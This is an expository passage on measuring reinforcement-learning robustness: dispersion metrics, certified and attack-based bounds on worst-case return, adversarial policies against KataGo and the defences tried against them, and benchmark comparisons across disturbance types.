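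On a simulated Ant robot with noisy actions, the typical MAD was 119 for SAC and 108 for TD3, both gradient-based algorithms, and 0.9 for evolution strategies. However, evolution strategies had a lower average return, so the best-scoring method depended on $\alpha$. On HalfCheetah, their advantage in reproducibility mostly disappeared. With noisy actions, their MAD was 182, compared with 210 for SAC and 139 for TD3.

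The MAD ignores rare failures, which is a weakness when safety matters. Flageat and colleagues motivate their score with a robot that cooks an excellent breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs otherwise. If all the excellent breakfasts are equally good, more than half of the returns equal the median, so the MAD is zero and the score does not penalise the burned eggs. The MAD is also zero for the risky option that gives 10 with probability 0.9, so that option scores 9 for every $\alpha$, above the safe option's 8. With the standard deviation of 3 in place of the MAD, its score would be $9-3\alpha$, and the safe option would score higher for any $\alpha$ above one third. The average of the worst tenth of returns also favours the safe option, at 8 compared with 0 for the risky one.

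None of these measures is a worst-case return, because they describe only luck in the undisturbed environment.

### Bounding the worst-case return

Freezing the policy simplifies the search for the worst disturbance because the agent becomes a fixed part of the adversary's environment. Zhang and colleagues show that the best adversary for a frozen policy is the solution of a decision process. When the adversary falsifies observations, its state is the true state, its action is the observation it shows the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Repeated Bellman updates converge to the exact worst-case values if the problem is small. For larger problems, a reinforcement learning algorithm can train the adversary but may not find the best one.

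An imperfect adversary still gives useful information. Any permitted disturbance leaves the policy with a return at least as high as its worst-case return, so every attack provides an upper bound. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no permitted disturbance can push the return below a certain level:

$$\text{certified return}\ \le\ J_{\mathcal U}(\pi)\ \le\ \text{return under any permitted attack}$$

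The bound by Zhang and colleagues on the return lost to false observations can certify a lower limit on a policy's worst-case return. The bound's constant is about 19,800 in the earlier example, so the policy loses at most 19.8 if the adversary provably cannot change the policy's action probabilities by more than 0.001 in any state. A policy with a nominal return of 60 then has a worst-case return of at least 40.2. If an attack reduces its return to 55, the worst-case return must lie between 40.2 and 55.

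Proofs about individual observations are weaker than a certificate for the whole return. The Atari proofs covered 95% to 98% of frames, but an adversary might still do serious damage by attacking the rest if a single mistake can end the game.

Even if policy A scores higher than policy B under the same attacks, A may have the lower worst-case return. Proving that A is more robust requires a certified lower bound on A's return that is higher than B's return under some attack.

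### What different attacks measure

In the robot experiments by Li and colleagues, the same frozen agents appeared much more robust under some of the six attacks than under others. The table shows the results on Ant for the ordinary agent and for BARPO, which combines the milder adversary with the ordinary objective.

| Test | Ordinary agent | BARPO agent |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5,381 | 5,024 |
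| Random noise | 5,329 | 4,979 |
| Attack based on the agent's own value estimates | 4,696 | 4,777 |
| Attack that changes the action most | 1,768 | 4,843 |
| Attack based on a more reliable value function | 1,097 | 4,171 |
| Trained attacker that chooses the false observation | −1,398 | 3,367 |
| Trained attacker that chooses how to shift the action | −3,107 | 2,825 |

After the first two attacks, the ordinary agent would have seemed quite robust, with a loss of at most 13%. Random noise simulates a faulty sensor rather than an intelligent opponent. The next three attacks choose each false observation separately, so they measure how much damage individual mistakes do. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls such attacks "myopic". They can miss a sequence of individually harmless errors that leads the agent into a trap.

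A trained attacker can plan such a sequence, but the learning problem is large when the observations are images. Sun and colleagues reduce it by training the attacker to choose only the most harmful change in the agent's behaviour. A separate search then looks for an observation that produces that change. Their method and the earlier trained attacker both target the true minimum return, so either would find the worst case if its search were perfect.

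Trained attackers can miss the worst case. On the Hopper robot, the two trained attackers reduced the BARPO agent's return to 1,728 and 1,908, but one of the step-by-step attacks reduced it to 1,340, so both missed the worst case by at least 388. An evaluation should include several kinds of attack and use the lowest return that any of them produces.

Taking the lowest of several noisy averages biases the result slightly downward. If six attacks are equally harmful and each average has a standard error of 100, the lowest will be about 127 below the true value on average. Repeating the most harmful attack on fresh episodes removes this bias.

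An evaluator can also look for weaknesses without training an attacker. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for situations in which a trained agent fails and does not need gradients. It uses quality-diversity search, which collects many different failures instead of only the worst one.

### Absolute returns and relative losses

Many studies summarise robustness as the percentage of its nominal return that an agent loses under attack. This measure can favour agents whose nominal return was already low. On Ant, under the worst measured attack, the return of the agent trained against the strongest adversary fell from 1,709 to 1,648, which Li and colleagues report as a 3.4% loss (3.6% from the rounded returns). The BARPO agent's return fell from 5,024 to 2,825, a loss of 43.8%. BARPO is far less robust by this measure, but it still earned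 1,177 more under attack. The standard error of that difference is about 143, so chance variation between test episodes does not explain it.

A relative score, such as the percentage of return lost under attack, can favour a policy that has lower returns both with and without attacks. On Walker2d, training with the strongest adversary plus the ordinary objective gave a nominal return of 4,206 and a worst measured return of 2,496 under attack, a loss of 41%. BARPO's returns were higher, at 4,732 and 2,699, but its loss was 43%.

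Percentages also depend on where zero is on the reward scale. If every episode has 1,000 steps, adding 1 to the reward at each step raises all returns by 1,000 without changing which policy is better. A fall from 2,000 to 1,000 would then become a fall from 3,000 to 2,000. The difference in return would still be 1,000, but the percentage loss would drop from 50% to 33%.

It is therefore better to report both absolute returns and compare policies on both at once. For Ant, this gives the following picture:

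| Training method | Nominal return | Worst measured return | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,381 | −3,107 | 158% |
| Zhang and colleagues' penalty | 5,367 | 2,355 | 56% |
| BARPO | 5,024 | 2,825 | 44% |
| RADIAL | 4,358 | 2,364 | 46% |
| WocaR | 4,069 | 1,830 | 55% |
| Strongest adversary | 1,709 | 1,648 | 4% |

BARPO beats each of the last three methods on both returns, so only the first three agents are on the measured frontier. Compared with ordinary PPO, the penalty raises the worst measured return by 5,462 and lowers the nominal return by 14, far less than the standard error of about 185. Compared with the penalty, BARPO lowers the nominal return by 343 and raises the worst measured return by 470. That gain has a standard error of about 250, so the evidence that BARPO protects better than the penalty on Ant is not very strong.

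### Several disturbance sizes

A result for a single disturbance size can also mislead, because the best policy may change with the size. In the example with the risky and the safe option, the risky option does better if the success probability falls by 0.05, but the safe one does better if it falls by 0.2. A plot of each policy's worst-case return against the size of the fall shows both results and the point where the curves cross.

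Testing uncertainty sets of several sizes also helps check the attacks. A larger set contains every disturbance in a smaller one, so the true worst-case return cannot rise as the set grows. If the measured worst-case return rises by more than chance would explain, the attack on the larger set missed the more harmful disturbance found in the smaller set. That disturbance gives a tighter upper bound on the larger set's true worst-case return.

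A curve for one frozen policy describes only that policy. Mapping the trade-off between nominal return and robustness requires policies trained for several disturbance sizes, or with several weights on the worst case, and each policy should be tested at every size. For each size, plotting the policies' nominal returns against their worst measured returns gives a measured frontier. The true frontier may be higher if better training would improve the policies, or lower if better attacks would reduce their worst measured returns.

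### A superhuman Go program with a large weakness

Strong performance under ordinary conditions can hide a weakness. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and ordinarily plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, yet amateurs could beat it easily. It beat KataGo by leading it into serious blunders, usually by getting it to misjudge the safety of a ring-shaped group of its own stones.

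In Go, the disturbance is an unfamiliar opponent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that Go has no fundamental trade-off between ordinary and robust performance, because one player's gain is always the other's loss. From a winning position, a perfect player beats every opponent, including an unfamiliar one. The weakness of the Go program KataGo against such opponents must therefore come from how it learned to play, and is not evidence that a robust program would have to play worse against normal opponents.

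Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, starts a small share of training games from positions that arise in the attack. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer.

Each defence failed against newly trained adversaries. The table shows some results for the first two defences. A "visit" is one step of the search the program runs before a move, and the researchers put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

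| Version of KataGo | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | New type of attack | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | Retrained version of the original | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on more attack positions | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Newly trained, separate from the rounds | 512 | 81% |
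| After nine rounds of defence | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences made the attacks harder, especially when the program searched more. According to the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, the separate adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But the ninth-round adversary won 42% at 65,536 visits, so the 4% reflected the separate adversary's limits rather than the program's worst case. Training the ninth-round adversary took 26% of the computing power used to train the defended program, while training the separate one took less than 5%.

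The vision transformer was also vulnerable to the original attack. The page *Vision transformer* estimates that it was just below superhuman strength at 32,768 visits. The attack had worked on several other Go programs, all with convolutional networks, so that type of network cannot be the only cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions in which it errs.

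The defended programs had lost at most a small percentage of games to the adversaries they had trained against. Those games measured how well each program had learned to beat a known attack, but gave little evidence of its worst-case performance. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified defences, describes a similar pattern in earlier machine learning research, where defences countered particular attacks and new attacks then defeated them. An evaluation of a finished policy should therefore include at least one adversary trained from scratch against the frozen policy.

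### Separating the disturbance from the training method

Researchers who propose a robust algorithm often test it on the type of disturbance it was designed for. This makes it hard to compare methods from different papers. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, published a library of 17 robust algorithms and 6 ordinary ones in October 2026 that specifies disturbances independently of the training method. Each specification states:

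- where the disturbance enters, for instance through the observations or the physics;
- which quantity changes, such as friction, and how large the change is;
- how the software generates the change, for example by random sampling or an adversarial search;
- when the change varies during an episode, and the random seed that makes it repeatable.

In the main benchmark, Chen and colleagues trained 14 robust and 6 ordinary algorithms on the undisturbed tasks, using their usual procedures and training budgets. They then froze the policies and ran them on the same 220 disturbances, with five training seeds and 20 episodes per condition. They rescaled returns with fixed reference values for each task, so that 0 usually corresponds to a random policy and 100 to a strong one. Because all methods share these values, the rescaling preserves the order of absolute returns, unlike a percentage of each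 agent's own nominal return.

The robust algorithms' average lead was 10.3 points under the smallest disturbances but only 5.1 points under the largest, and both groups did worse as the disturbances grew. For gravity on Hopper, the smallest disturbance was a 10% change and the largest was 40%. These averages do not measure worst-case return, since only 8 of the 220 conditions used an adversary and the rest changed quantities such as gravity, friction or motor strength by fixed amounts. Chen and colleagues also note that the gains come partly from the strength of the underlying learning algorithm. Because the training budgets were fixed, it is unclear how much of the lead would remain after convergence.

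In further tests, an algorithm's intended purpose did not reliably predict its strengths. Among algorithms that learn by interacting with the environment, one designed for false observations did best against both disturbed observations and disturbed actions. Another, which trains with randomly varied physics, did best both when the physics changed and when actions arrived late. When several disturbances occurred together, the strongest algorithms scored less than half of what they did without disturbances.

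The size of a disturbance was also a poor predictor of the harm it did. Chen and colleagues tested a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, on inserting a battery into a computer mouse. The strongest blur reduced its performance to 33% of normal. A change in brightness altered the images about seven times as much but hardly affected performance. A claim about how much image change an agent tolerates is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the type of change.

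Task success can also leave out something the designer cares about. In a drawer-opening task for a robot arm, two methods succeeded in nearly every episode, but one stayed within the joint strain limit in 84% of episodes and the other never did. This is a reason to measure quantities such as joint strain separately if the reward does not include them.

### Finding the source of a gap

After measuring both returns for an ordinary and a robust agent, the experimenter still has to explain the gap between them. They can test each possible cause by changing it and keeping everything else fixed. If an experiment changes two things at once, such as the adversary and the number of training steps, either could have caused the result.

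The effects of separate changes may not add up. If switching exploration off reduces a gap of 300 by 40, and more data reduces it by 100, doing both could reduce it by more or less than 140. A final run with all the helpful changes shows how much of the gap remains. The experiment with smaller observation errors shows how much of the gap depends on the size of the errors. Because smaller errors make the problem itself easier, the experiment doesn't show whether a better policy could have avoided that part of the gap at the original error size.

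| Source of the gap | Experiment | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory actions | Switch exploration off, then continue training as it falls to zero | The gap shrinks in either stage |
| Scarce data | Collect more data, including on actions the agent avoids, with the designer's tolerance fixed | The gap keeps shrinking as data arrive |
| Changed environment | Solve a small version of the task exactly, with and without the adversary | A gap remains between the two exact solutions |
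| Corrupted observations | Train and test again with smaller observation errors | The gap shrinks with the size of the errors |
| Limits of neural network training | Use a milder adversary or a new starting policy, and test against the original disturbances | A new policy improves one return without lowering the other |
| Errors in the reward | Recompute both agents' returns with a corrected reward, then retrain | The gap changes size or reverses |
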